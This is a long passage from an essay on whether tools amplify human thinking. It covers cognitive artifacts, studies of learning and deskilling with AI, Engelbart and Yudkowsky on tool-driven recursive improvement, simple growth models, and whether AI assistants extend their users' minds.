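People often describe technology as an amplifier of thought. McCarty (2019), in *cognitive prosthetics, expert systems*, a post to a digital humanities discussion group, quotes Hutchins's remark that this has become commonplace and asks, "We do this, no?" Hutchins (1999), in *Cognitive Artifacts*, takes an objection to the idea from Michael Cole and Peg Griffin, who questioned it in 1980, and applies it to memory. When someone writes a thing down and reads it later, their memory has not become stronger. The person has used different skills, including writing and reading, to do a job that memory might have done.

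Norman's 1991 distinction between a system view and a personal view of artifacts allows both descriptions to be correct. In the system view, an observer sees that the person and the artifact together can do more than the person could alone, while in the personal view, the artifact changes what the person has to do. In Norman's example, an observer sees that a person with a checklist forgets less, but the person now has to draw up the list, remember to look at it, and read and interpret it. The two views do not conflict because they have different units of analysis. Hutchins denies that the navigator's own abilities have grown, but he can still say that the navigator with a slide rule finds speeds faster and more reliably.

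A game in Norman's *The Power of Representation* shows how much difference changing the task can make. Two players take turns choosing a digit from 1 to 9, and no digit can be used twice. The first to hold three digits that add up to 15 wins. Suppose your opponent has 8, 4 and 5, you have 2 and 3, and it is your turn. To avoid losing, you have to check each pair of your opponent's digits. Eight and four need a 3 and eight and five need a 2, which are both taken, but four and five need a 6, so you must take it. If the digits are instead written in a square, with rows of 4, 3, 8, then 9, 5, 1, then 2, 7, 6, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and the game is noughts and crosses. Your opponent has two squares of a diagonal, and you can see at once that you have to block the corner with the 6.

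The square replaces arithmetic with looking, which people do well, but it doesn't improve anyone's arithmetic. Norman points out that the adding version would be easier for a computer, because a program has to calculate whether three marks lie in a line. The best form for a problem therefore depends on who or what is solving it.

A tool can also move the hard part of a task without making it easier. Norman describes a study of pharmacy boxes for sorting pills by day and hour. Once somebody has filled a box correctly, the patient only has to open the right compartment, but filling it still requires interpreting the prescriptions, which was the original difficulty. One patient put twice the recommended dose into one kind of box. Patients tended to fill another kind correctly, but took more than nine minutes on average. The psychologist Ruth Day had more success by changing the prescription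 itself. Doctors had given an 81-year-old man a list of six medicines with instructions for each, which suited the doctor and the pharmacist. Day rearranged it as a table with the times of day along the top, so a patient could find the pills to take at lunch by reading down one column. In her experiments, people interpreted the table more accurately than the list.

The word "amplify" does little harm as a loose description of what a person and a tool can do together, but it misleads when we try to predict how the person will do on a different task, or later without the tool. If a slide rule amplified a navigator's mathematical ability, we would expect him to be better at other sums too, and perhaps to keep some of the benefit after he put it away. If it only gives him an easier task, we should expect neither.

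### With the tool and without it

Educational psychologists needed to separate these possibilities because schools want pupils to keep what they gain. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) distinguished effects with a tool, which occur while someone is using it, from effects of a tool, which remain afterwards. They also argued that computers, like writing before them, improve intellectual performance most when the user is consciously engaged in the work.

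Two years later, in *Person-plus*, Perkins named the two units of analysis the person-solo (someone without outside resources) and the person-plus (the same person together with notes, instruments and other people). He imagines a student who keeps careful notes on the events of 1066. Most theories of learning count only what is in the student's head. Perkins suggests that the student and the notebook have learned as a system, and that some of what they learned is on the page.

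Perkins's reason is his equivalent access hypothesis, which holds that thinking and learning depend on what knowledge the system contains, what form it takes, how easily the system can retrieve it and how well it can build on it, not on whether the knowledge is inside the head. He admits that even a well-indexed notebook does not work exactly like a well-memorised set of facts, a difference Rupert emphasises much more. Perkins's claim is about which properties to compare. An engineer designing a bridge uses remembered principles along with tables of the strength of materials, drawings, and software that can rotate the design on a screen. It would be odd to judge the engineer's skill at designing bridges without the tables, drawings and software.

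Pupils study with textbooks and encyclopedias, then sit examinations with only pen and paper. Perkins thinks schools are justified in having some concern for what people can do alone, but that they neglect the skill of working with outside resources. They assume what he calls the fingertip effect, in which people automatically make good use of any aid within reach. He cites research on students who wrote with word processors. The software made it easy to reorganise a whole essay, but most students used it to correct spelling, grammar and small points of style. Experienced writers did use it to reorganise their texts, but they had already been doing that by hand, with more trouble. So even the effects with a tool depend partly on what the user can already do.

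Hutchins expects that skills people use often with an artifact will become highly developed, while skills it displaces may waste away. To test this, researchers have to take the tool away and compare its users with similar people who never had it. If they assign the tool at random, they can be more confident that it caused any difference in skill, rather than the users having been better or worse from the start.

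Research on the abacus, a frame of sliding beads for arithmetic, meets this standard. With enough practice, children can learn to calculate by picturing the beads. *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (Barner et al., 2016) reports a randomised trial of this training with 204 children in India, who were five to seven years old when it began. After three years, the trained children did better at arithmetic than the others. The training had not changed their basic cognitive abilities, including working memory, and children who started with better spatial working memory learned the most from it. The trained children had learned a method they could use without the frame, so a tool can have lasting value without improving any basic ability.

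### Search engines and memory

Cognitive offloading is the use of something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task requires, such as writing down a carried digit or saving a file instead of memorising it. The best-known study of its effect on memory is *Google Effects on Memory* by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011). In one experiment, people read 40 trivial facts and typed them into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase what they typed remembered more than those who believed it would save it. In another experiment, the computer showed people which folder it had saved each fact in, and they remembered the folders better than the facts.

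The study also tested whether people think of computers when they do not know an answer. After hard general-knowledge questions, participants were slower to name the colour of words connected with computers, which Sparrow and colleagues interpreted as a sign that they were already thinking about computers. Camerer and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate this experiment in a project covering 21 social science studies published in *Nature* and *Science*. They confirmed the main finding of 13, but not of this one.

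The failure does not directly affect the experiments on saved and deleted facts, which used a different method. Schooler and Storm (2021) revisited those experiments and found that people remembered saved information less well than deleted information if they thought the saving was reliable. That makes sense, since people have little reason to rely on a store that may lose the information.

Even if these results are right, they provide little evidence about whether search engines weaken memory. The experiments measured how well people learned particular facts that they expected to see again. A person who doesn't bother to learn a saved fact may still have as good a memory as before. Evidence of a lasting loss would have to show that heavy users of search engines became worse at remembering things they were trying to learn.

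### Learning with AI

Research on AI and skill is recent. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 565 empirical papers on digital technology in general and 22 more on AI. All the AI studies tested people on a single occasion, except for two with components lasting some weeks. Most were cross-sectional, comparing people at one time without assigning anyone to use AI. If such a study found that frequent users think less critically, AI might be the cause, or people who dislike hard thinking might use it more. The AI studies also relied heavily on self-reports. The review covers only harm, so it does not estimate whether people gain or lose overall.

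A few studies have used stronger designs. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher went over a topic, then the pupils practised problems and took a test without help. For the practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had a chatbot, based on OpenAI's language model GPT-4, that would answer whatever they asked. A third group used a tutoring version of the chatbot. Its instructions were to give hints, not complete answers, and they included the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes that teachers expected pupils to make.

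During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. On the test that followed, compared with pupils who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower and those who had used the tutor did about as well.

If we take the pupil and tutor together as the unit, performance more than doubled, but the tutor had no clear effect on how pupils performed alone afterwards. The ordinary chatbot also improved performance while pupils used it, but it left them worse off on their own than ordinary practice would have.

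The ordinary chatbot's answers were right only about half the time, so pupils may have learned its mistakes as well as relied on it too much. The tutor gave hints, but it was also more accurate because it had the correct solutions. The experiment therefore shows that the design made a difference, but not how much of that difference came from the hints. A later model that always got the sums right would eliminate false answers, but pupils could still copy from it without learning anything.

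Adults who already have related skills can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe a randomised experiment with 52 software developers, most of them early in their careers. The developers knew Python but had not used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. All of them had to complete tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the code. They then took a quiz on the library without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the others. They had finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

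The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Developers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them, which presumably taught them how the library behaved. Seifert and Hutchins likewise found that navigators learn from mistakes they have to correct.

In the AI group, developers who asked the assistant for explanations, or made sure they understood the code it produced, scored 65 per cent or more on the test. Those who had it write the code or fix their errors scored below 40. The developers chose how to use the assistant, so these comparisons are not randomised, and the curious developers might have done well anyway. Each pattern of use also involved only a few people. The developers took the test soon after a short task, so the results don't show whether those who rely on AI for a year catch up through practice or fall further behind. Both researchers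 did the work at Anthropic, a company that sells AI coding assistants.

### Losing a skill

The Turkish pupils and the developers learned less than they could have, but someone who already has a skill might also lose it by letting a tool do the work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss among 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. The centres began using AI late in 2021 to point out possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did many examinations without it.

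In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). In the three months afterwards, the figure for examinations without AI was 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The drop was six percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Other explanations are more plausible. This observational study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to start using AI or continue without it. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The second period also had far more examinations, 1,382 including those with AI, and busier doctors may have been less thorough. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have been less attentive without its prompts rather than less able to recognise a growth. They might have recovered quickly if the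 centres had switched the AI off for good.

With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients during the second period. That was about three points higher than in examinations without AI in the same months, but about three points lower than the doctors' own results before they had AI. Neither comparison establishes what effect AI had, but together they show a problem with measuring a tool's benefit by switching it off some of the time. If using the tool weakens people's unaided performance, the measured benefit will include making up for a loss that the tool caused.

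### What the tool leaves the user to do

Perkins's idea of executive function, the part of thinking that chooses what to do next, gives one way to understand why design matters. People often do well to hand this function over. Someone assembling a stereo, for example, should follow clear instructions, because they don't need to learn how to assemble another. But a learner has to practise making the choices at some point, so Perkins judges a teaching aid by whether it eventually gives the learner that chance. Pupils in Turkey could leave every step of a solution to the ordinary chatbot, while the tutor's hints left them some of the choices. The developers who asked for explanations kept more of the decisions than those who asked for finished code.

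This can't be the whole explanation, because pupils who used the tutor ended up no better at mathematics than those who practised with books and notes. Keeping people involved may prevent a loss without producing a gain. The children with the abacus trained for three years in a method they could eventually use without the frame, and a tool designed to get a task done will rarely require that much training.

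Not every lost skill matters. A navigator who always uses the three-minute rule may forget how to convert yards and minutes on paper without getting worse at his job, as long as the fixes are three minutes apart. The *Palau*'s crew didn't need to add up compass corrections until the gyrocompass failed, and then they had to do it quickly and were out of practice.

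## Does a person with tools count as an upgraded improver?

If Hutchins is right, a slide rule doesn't make a navigator better at arithmetic. The tool could still upgrade an improver, because the capacity to make further improvements may belong to a person and their tools together. For example, an engineer who designs calculating instruments could use them to finish her next one sooner, even without a better brain.

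### Engelbart's plan

Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, wanted to make this kind of upgrade deliberately. His report *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) argued that people's intelligence is probably not what limits how well they solve problems. Their problem-solving also depends on artifacts, language (including the concepts they use to divide up the world), methods, and training in all of these. A person of ordinary ability who grew up without cars or libraries could not drive through traffic or request a book, but could learn to do both in small steps.

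Engelbart treated a trained person and their artifacts, language and methods as one system to be redesigned. At first he rejected the phrase "intelligence amplifier" because he did not plan to increase anyone's native intelligence. He later accepted it to mean that the whole system has the amplified intelligence. Hutchins could accept the phrase in that sense.

One of Engelbart's examples is an imaginary typewriter with a pen-like reader that copies any line of text the user passes it over. Word processors have since made copying even easier. He expected the time saved on retyping to be only the first benefit. A writer who can redraft easily can put thoughts down in any order and sort them out later, or keep working files that used to be too much trouble. More complicated ways of working become practical, and simple abilities that were no help before may become useful. A small change to one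 step can therefore lead someone to reorganise much of their work.

Engelbart's strategy was to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to get the next ones. He recommended starting with computer programmers, partly because programs are easy to test and partly because the research itself would need a lot of programming. The researchers would be "developing better tools for a class to which they themselves belong", which he called the "basic regenerative feature" of the plan. He saw no reason why the gains should not eventually compare with those in personal travel since horses and sailing boats, but he presented this as a hypothesis and wanted experiments to measure the gains, "if any".

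Clark and Chalmers suggest that something similar has been going on for much longer. They describe people brainstorming round a table and a philosopher who develops her ideas by writing them down, and they think language may have evolved partly to let people extend their thinking in these ways. This is why they suggest that language helped to cause the recent "intellectual explosion", though they don't try to measure its contribution. Still, language is a good candidate for an upgrade to improvers, because people use it to criticise and teach methods, including methods of writing things down.

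### The unchanged brain

On the other side, Yudkowsky argues that the tools have changed while the brain that designs them has not. He writes that all known technological progress is the work of "essentially constant human brain architectures". He allows that people may have kept evolving over the last ten thousand years, but not enough to change the brain's basic plan, which still has about 1,250 cubic centimetres of tissue and the same main parts. An engineer can use today's computer to design a better computer, but not a better brain for herself.

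Yudkowsky uses Moore's law, the trend for computing power to double about every 18 months, to suggest what a person with tools is missing. The researchers behind this trend kept thinking at the same speed. Suppose instead that they ran on the computers they were designing. The first doubling would take 18 months, but they would then be thinking twice as fast, so the second would take 9 and the third 4.5. However many doublings followed, the total time would never exceed 36 months. Yudkowsky thinks this shows that research would go much faster if researchers could use their gains to improve their own minds. He doesn't believe the scenario as a forecast, because physical limits would intervene, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than speed.

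In *Engelbart*, an earlier blog post about Engelbart's plan to augment intellect, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that people overestimate how much of their thinking a tool can affect. They can choose whether to say the word "apple", but they cannot observe how their visual system lets them picture an apple upside down. He supposes that struggling with a typewriter accounts for only a tenth as much of the work of writing as Engelbart believed. A word processor would then improve writing by about 2 per cent instead of the expected 20 per cent, because it does not help the brain come up with good arguments. The figures are hypothetical, and he admits to reading "heavily between the lines" of Engelbart's report.

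Tools sometimes take over this hidden work. The Tetris button turns a shape so that the player doesn't have to picture it turned, which is close to the apple example. But it works only for the shapes in one game, and it doesn't help anyone design a better game. The estimate of 2 per cent also covers only the time spent struggling with the typewriter, whereas Engelbart expected the larger gains to come from new ways of working. Writers may not make those gains. The students in the research that Perkins cites mostly used word processors for small corrections, and Yudkowsky once met a science-fiction author who had gone back to a typewriter because he was tempted to polish too much on a word processor.

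The constancy of the brain is also evidence for the other side. Yudkowsky notes that people have not needed larger brains to keep producing more sophisticated technology, and that economic output was already growing exponentially in 2000 BC and in 1600, but with much longer doubling times than today. Growth has therefore sped up a great deal while brains have stayed much the same. The population has grown too, so tools can't explain all of the speedup, but it would be strange if they explained none of it. In a comment under his post, Yudkowsky says that humanity is in a "FOOM", his word for runaway improvement, compared with the rest of the biosphere. He thus accepts that people have become much more capable, but claims that changing the brain as well would bring far faster growth.

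### Four tests

It is easier to see where the two sides disagree if we divide the question into four:

1. Does the person with the tool improve things faster than the same person without it?
2. Does the gain reach the work of making tools and methods, or only the work of using them?
3. Does each gain help to produce the next?
4. Which step stays at its old speed?

An engineer whose slide rule helps her design better slide rules is an upgraded improver, even if the benefit is small and never leads to another. The definition requires only that her capacity to make improvements has increased. An intelligence explosion would require much more, because each gain would have to produce further gains, and no step could hold the process back by staying at its old speed.

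The *Palau*'s crew improved their method of calculation after the gyrocompass failed, but there is no sign that they became better at finding methods. Laboratories that use one instrument to design the next are more likely to have become better at this. Yudkowsky's example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, falls between these cases. If a programmer runs the compiler on its own code, it may become 50 per cent faster. This improves a tool for making tools, but the faster version still applies the same tricks, so running it on itself again brings no further gain.

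Yudkowsky uses *k* for the amount of further improvement that each improvement leads to. If *k* is a half, a gain of 10 per cent leads to another of 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on, adding up to only about 20. If *k* is greater than 1, each gain is larger than the one before. In his post about Engelbart, Yudkowsky imagines a tool that makes people 50 per cent more productive, which leads to a further 10 per cent and then 1 per cent. These gains compound to about 67 per cent, by which point the effect has almost run out.

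The size of each gain matters, and so does the time before it leads to the next. Yudkowsky takes *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small fraction of neutrons that were released late. If *k* had been the same for the neutrons released immediately, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. He offers this as a simple example of growth, not as evidence about minds. But gains from tools often take time to lead to further gains too, because people have to learn a new tool, and sometimes build a factory, before they can use it to make another.

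### How the remaining work limits the gain

A simple formula gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If a tool makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose the engineer spends 32 hours of a 40-hour design job calculating and the other 8 deciding what to try, so that *p* is 0.8. A machine that calculates ten times as fast reduces the 32 hours to 3.2. The job then takes 11.2 hours, so she finishes it about 3.6 times as fast. Even if calculation took no time, she would still need 8 hours to decide what to try, so she could never finish the job more than 5 times as fast.

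These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the most useful next improvement can change. Deciding took a fifth of her time before she had the machine and now takes more than two thirds. Doubling the machine's speed again would save her 1.6 hours, while a method that halved the time she spends deciding would save 4.

Sometimes a tool can speed up only a small part of the work. If each instrument takes a day of arithmetic and a month of trials, cutting the arithmetic to an hour makes the whole process only about 3 per cent faster. Yudkowsky retells a story from Microsoft in which 43 people had a say in the menu for shutting down Windows Vista. After more than a year, they had a couple of hundred lines of code. A better code editor would hardly have helped, since agreeing on the menu evidently took far longer than typing the code.

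His argument about the typewriter also concerns the size of *p*. A word processor that removed all the typewriter's difficulties would make writing 20 per cent faster only if those difficulties took up a sixth of the work. If they took up a sixtieth, removing them would make writing about 1.7 per cent faster, however good the word processor was.

But the formula applies only when people keep doing the same mix of work. The engineer with the fast machine may start testing designs she would never have considered when each took 32 hours to calculate. Engelbart's definition of augmentation includes this, since it covers solving problems that had seemed insoluble as well as solving others more quickly. If she could not have done a task at all without the tool, she has no earlier time to compare with, and a calculation based on her old timetable will miss the benefit.

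### When tools help to make better tools

The formula deals with a single gain. To see what happens when people use each new tool to make the next, let *T* be the quality of their tools and *H* the amount of human effort they put into improving them. A simple model of how fast the tools improve is

dT/dt = cHT^φ

The left-hand side is the rate at which *T* increases over time, and *c* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent φ (phi) represents how the quality of existing tools affects how easy it is to make better ones. It combines two opposing effects, since good tools make invention easier but the easiest inventions may already have been made.

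If *H* stays the same, each doubling of *T* takes 2^(1 − φ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes ten years. The values of φ are again only illustrations.

| φ | Second doubling | Third doubling | Long-run pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 40 years | 160 years | Tools keep improving, by smaller and smaller steps |
| 0.5 | 14 years | 20 years | The steps get larger, but each doubling takes longer |
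| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | Steady exponential growth |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | All the doublings together take less than 20 years |

When φ is below 0, engineers achieve less each year despite having better tools, because the remaining inventions are harder. When φ is between 0 and 1, better tools make the yearly improvement grow, but more slowly than *T*, so the percentage growth rate falls. When φ is exactly 1, the percentage growth rate stays constant. When φ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the model predicts infinite quality at a fixed date. No real tool could reach that, so some limit that the model leaves out would have to take effect first.

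People whose brains don't change can therefore produce any of these patterns. As long as φ stays at 1, they can keep doubling the quality of their tools without becoming any cleverer. Similarly, *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* finds that a self-improving machine's intelligence grows exponentially if each further unit of improvement takes the same amount of applied intelligence. Exponential growth is thus possible with either a fixed mind and steadily improving tools or a mind that improves itself, depending on how difficult the improvements are.

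The model also clarifies what the fixed-brain argument adds. In the Moore's law example, researchers who think at a constant speed already produce exponential growth, which corresponds to φ = 1. When they run on their own computers, their effort rises in proportion to *T*, and this extra factor of *T* raises the power from 1 to 2. That is the last row of the table, and it gives the same halving of the doubling time, from 18 months to 9 to 4.5. If φ were 0.5, the power would rise to only 1.5, and the whole series of doublings would take about 61 months instead of 36. If φ were below 0, each doubling would take longer than the last even for researchers running on their own computers.

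It is hard to estimate φ from history because human effort has changed over time. Yudkowsky notes that Intel put exponentially more researcher-hours into successive generations of chips. If human effort grows by 4 per cent a year and φ is 0.5, growth in tool quality will settle at 8 per cent a year. Anyone who looked only at the tools would see steady exponential growth and might conclude that φ was 1. But if the number of researchers stopped rising, growth would slow.

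### When people become the bottleneck

In this model, better tools can always make up for limited human effort. Suppose that each improvement instead needs people and tools together, as when somebody has to check every design that a machine produces. Let *H* be the amount of machine work that the people can keep up with, measured in the same units as *T*. A model for this case is

dT/dt = c × min(H, T)

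where min(*H*, *T*) is whichever of the two is smaller. While the tools are poor, they are the bottleneck. Every improvement in them speeds up the next, so growth is exponential. Once *T* exceeds *H*, the people are the bottleneck, and the tools improve by the same amount each year however good they become.

For example, let *T* start at 1 and at first double every ten years, and let *H* be 8. The tools reach 8 after 30 years. The next doubling takes about 14 years, the one after that about 29, and the next about 58. For the first 30 years, this process is indistinguishable from exponential growth that never slows down. A long record of improvement through tools is therefore weak evidence that it will continue, unless we also know how close people are to being the limiting step.

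The result is very different if tools can do the people's part of the work. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* expresses the work of a team and the work of the system it is building in the same units and adds them. The team does most of the work while the system is weak, but if the system keeps improving, its contribution eventually becomes so large that the team's hardly matters. In the example above, adding the two contributions means replacing min(*H*, *T*) with *H* + *T*. With human effort at 8 and brains unchanged in both cases, tools that still need people would reach about 25 after 60 years, while tools that can work in their place would reach nearly 570.

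Gains can build on one another even if the brain stays fixed, as the model with φ equal to 1 shows. But if every improvement needs a certain amount of human thought, and tools can neither supply that thought nor make it more productive, the brain will eventually limit the pace of improvement.

People have often used tools to avoid doing a step of their work mentally. A slide rule saves a navigator from dividing, and the lines on a chart save a plotter from doing trigonometry. A person still has to choose the problem and decide whether the answer is good enough. Engelbart called the part of this work that selects which procedure to use and when "executive capability", and he counted it among the most important parts of any task. But he also imagined a computer taking it over for short periods. In a fictional demonstration, a worker called Joe starts a procedure for defining a new concept,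 then answers the computer's questions for a little over a minute. Joe remarks that the computer is now "in the executive seat" and that he doesn't have to remember the rules it is applying.

Adding more people is another way to increase *H* without changing anyone's brain. Yudkowsky thinks this is usually a poor substitute for better minds. He quotes the programmers' saying that nine women can't have a baby in one month, and he doubts that any number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output. But more people can help when the work divides easily, as it may when checking many separate designs.

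The fixed step may also lie outside the brain. Yudkowsky calculates that a mind running a million times as fast as a human's could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, provided the thinking doesn't have to wait for the outside world. With such a mind, the engineer would still have to wait for the month of trials on each new instrument. A better way of running trials, which might well be a tool, would help her more than a faster brain.

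### Does the answer depend on where we draw the boundary?

Someone could object that this depends on the unit of analysis. Buying a better slide rule upgrades the improver if the improver is the engineer together with the slide rule, but not if it is the engineer's brain alone. A defender of embedded cognition might say that the engineer is the same improver as before, now working in better surroundings.

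Whether we count an engineer's tools as part of her mind determines what we should call the upgraded improver, but it doesn't change how long she takes to design her next instrument or whether that instrument shortens the work on the one after it. If she used to need a month for a design and now needs a week, she has saved three weeks either way.

An argument should still treat the same thing as the improver throughout, whether that is the brain alone or the person with their tools. It is a mistake to credit the person and their tools with centuries of progress, then cite the brain alone as proof that nothing about the improver has changed. It is also a mistake to call a person upgraded because their tools are better, then expect them to be a better designer without those tools.

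Where the boundary of an improver is drawn affects whether gains feed back, because a group can reinvest only in work it does itself. Yudkowsky considers a company that creates 1 per cent of the technical progress it uses and gets the rest from outside. If a new tool makes its staff 50 per cent more productive, the progress available to the company rises by only 0.5 per cent. The company still has to wait for other firms to make better chips. A system that includes all the firms makes its own chips, so one improvement in chip design can help produce the next. Gains may therefore build on one another across an industry while fading within each company in it.

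Yudkowsky uses this to explain what happened to Engelbart's inventions. The mouse spread across the world as part of what he calls a "broad slow cascade" that blended into ordinary economic growth, and it didn't give one group a lead that kept increasing. Drawing a wider boundary around the improver makes this kind of growth easier to find but harder to explain. Across a whole economy, the number of engineers has risen along with the quality of their tools, and either could make inventions come faster.

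## Is an AI assistant an extension of its user's mind?

An AI assistant that an engineer uses to talk over a design is harder to classify than a slide rule. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of human writing to generate text. They can keep notes for a user, as Otto's notebook does, but they also produce answers that nobody wrote down beforehand. Clark and Chalmers gave four conditions that made the notebook a clear case of an extended mind, and an assistant meets some of them much better than others.

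### The notebook's four conditions

The first condition is constant use. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's capabilities and use, cites a survey in which 31 per cent of American adults reported interacting with AI several times a day. That figure is for AI in general, and Otto uses his notebook far more often than that, since he rarely acts without it. Still, some people probably rely on an assistant as heavily as Otto relies on his notebook for one kind of work, such as writing code.

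The assistant also has to stay the same. A notebook changes only if someone writes in it or damages it, but a provider can alter or withdraw an assistant overnight. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, report that OpenAI's retirement of its GPT-4o model in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users and caused a public outcry. Those users knew about the change, but a user can also miss one. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, retells an example in which the philosopher Robert Clowes imagines a man called Cloud-Otto, who keeps a list of his favourite places in New York in an online app. The company changes its free service, and the app now shows him the city's ten most popular places instead. He doesn't notice and keeps trusting the list as if it were his own.

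Anyone with a phone can easily consult an assistant, but its answer usually doesn't exist until someone asks for it, whereas Otto's notebook had "53rd Street" in it before he looked. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) describes how a model produces an answer. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks one of the most likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Asking the same question twice can therefore produce different answers. Otto supposedly believed the address before he looked it up, but if an assistant would answer "53rd" on some attempts and "51st" on others, it is hard to say what its user believed before asking.

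Margondai and colleagues think the comparison fails on the third condition, automatic endorsement. They cite research in which language models expressed 80 to 100 per cent confidence whether or not they were right, and theoretical work arguing that even a well-calibrated model must invent some rare facts. The confidence finding dates from 2024, and newer models may do better, but a careful user still has reason to check. Otto trusts his notebook without checking it, so Margondai and colleagues conclude that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended".

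They add that the technology fails the condition because it is too capable for automatic endorsement. That seems to be the wrong reason, since people accept a calculator's answers without a thought even though it is far better at sums than they are. People need to check an assistant because its errors are hard to predict and sound like its correct answers. The condition also describes what users do, not what they ought to do, so an assistant could count as part of a user's mind if the user carelessly trusts it, but only as an adviser if the user is careful.

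An assistant most clearly fails the fourth condition, past endorsement. "53rd Street" is in the notebook because Otto once accepted it, but users have never seen most of what an assistant could tell them. The exception is what they have told it themselves, since many chatbots now save details from earlier conversations. If Otto mentions that he likes a certain museum and the chatbot saves the remark, it is there because he endorsed it.

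Clark later dropped this condition, and Margondai and colleagues don't apply it. Dropping it makes little difference for Otto's notebook, since he wrote nearly everything in it. With an assistant, it leads to the absurd conclusion that someone who trusted every answer would already believe whatever the assistant would say about Peruvian tax law, without ever having wondered about it. Sprevak raised the same objection about a library, but an assistant's answers are much easier to reach than a book on a shelf. A defender of extended beliefs can restore the fourth condition, which leaves only the saved notes, or give up the claim about beliefs and argue that an assistant sometimes takes part in the processing, as paper does in long multiplication.

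### Looser kinds of extension

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark (2025) says "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems" and sees our use of AI as the latest example. He says that recognising this tendency should change how we think about AI's threats and promises. This is a good reason not to regard reliance on AI as unnatural, but it doesn't settle whether a particular assistant is part of its user's mind.

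Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) introduce the cognitive extender in *AI Extenders*. They define it as something outside the person, physical or virtual, that is coupled to them so as to enable or improve their cognition, and whose whole benefit disappears when it is removed. Sometimes removal leaves the person less able than they were before they had the extender, because their own ability has declined in the meantime. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that uses AI.

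Hernández-Orallo and Vold use translation to distinguish extension from outsourcing and internalisation. A person who gives a program a whole novel and collects the result has outsourced the work. Someone who studies the program's output and learns to translate better without it has internalised part of the skill. Extension lies between the two, as when someone who knows a little of both languages works through a text with the program, learns where it fails, and corrects sentences that make no sense. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect the person and program together to translate much better than either could alone.

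Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition does not require automatic endorsement, which is why Margondai and colleagues prefer it. In the translation example, the user's corrections are part of what makes the pair good. But the definition is very broad. A reading lamp enables Otto to use his notebook at night, and he loses that benefit entirely when he switches it off. To exclude the lamp, Hernández-Orallo and Vold have to rely on their requirement of tight coupling, which they admit has no sharp boundary. Adams and Aizawa would ask, as they did about the notebook, why close interaction should make something part of a mind.

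Hernández-Orallo and Vold also say that an extender must not be autonomous. A programmer who accepts an assistant's suggestions line by line may be using an extender, while one who hands over a whole task and comes back an hour later has outsourced it. Because the same assistant can be used in both ways, "extender" better describes a way of using an assistant than the assistant itself.

Developers might benefit from having an AI assistant counted as part of its user's mind. If a doctor who uses a diagnosis program counts as an extended doctor, the program's mistakes may seem to be the doctor's. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that this could dilute the developer's responsibility, and that companies might use extended people to get around rules against autonomous systems.

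Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think even a broader notion of extension misses what is new. They imagine someone at a conference who calls the philosopher Gilles Deleuze inspiring but can't find the word to criticize his writing. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker uses it. The opinion was the speaker's, but the colleague supplied part of the sentence. An AI system that completes text can do this thousands of times a day.

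One objection to the usual conditions for extension is that they assume only the person generates anything. On that assumption, a tool that feels effortless seems well integrated because it responds only to its user's intentions. But a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements may feel perfectly smooth to use while it anticipates the player's intentions and alters the stroke in ways the player doesn't notice, so smoothness is no longer a sign that the player is in charge.

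*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) points out that writing with pen and paper, or a keyboard and screen, was still organised around the writer, who both drafted and edited. A language model can now do either. The paper calls this new case midtended cognition, between "intended" and "extended". It occurs when a system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally produces something, and the person keeps some sense of being its author.

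Most chatbot use doesn't qualify as midtended cognition. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo rank cases by the size of the pieces of text that the person and the system exchange. When the pieces are paragraphs or whole texts, they call the exchange a conversation, much like writing a paper with a colleague who drafts alternate sections. Midtended cognition involves smaller pieces, such as single words. An engineer who asks a chatbot for a report is having a conversation, but if she accepts completions as she types, she may be engaged in midtended cognition.

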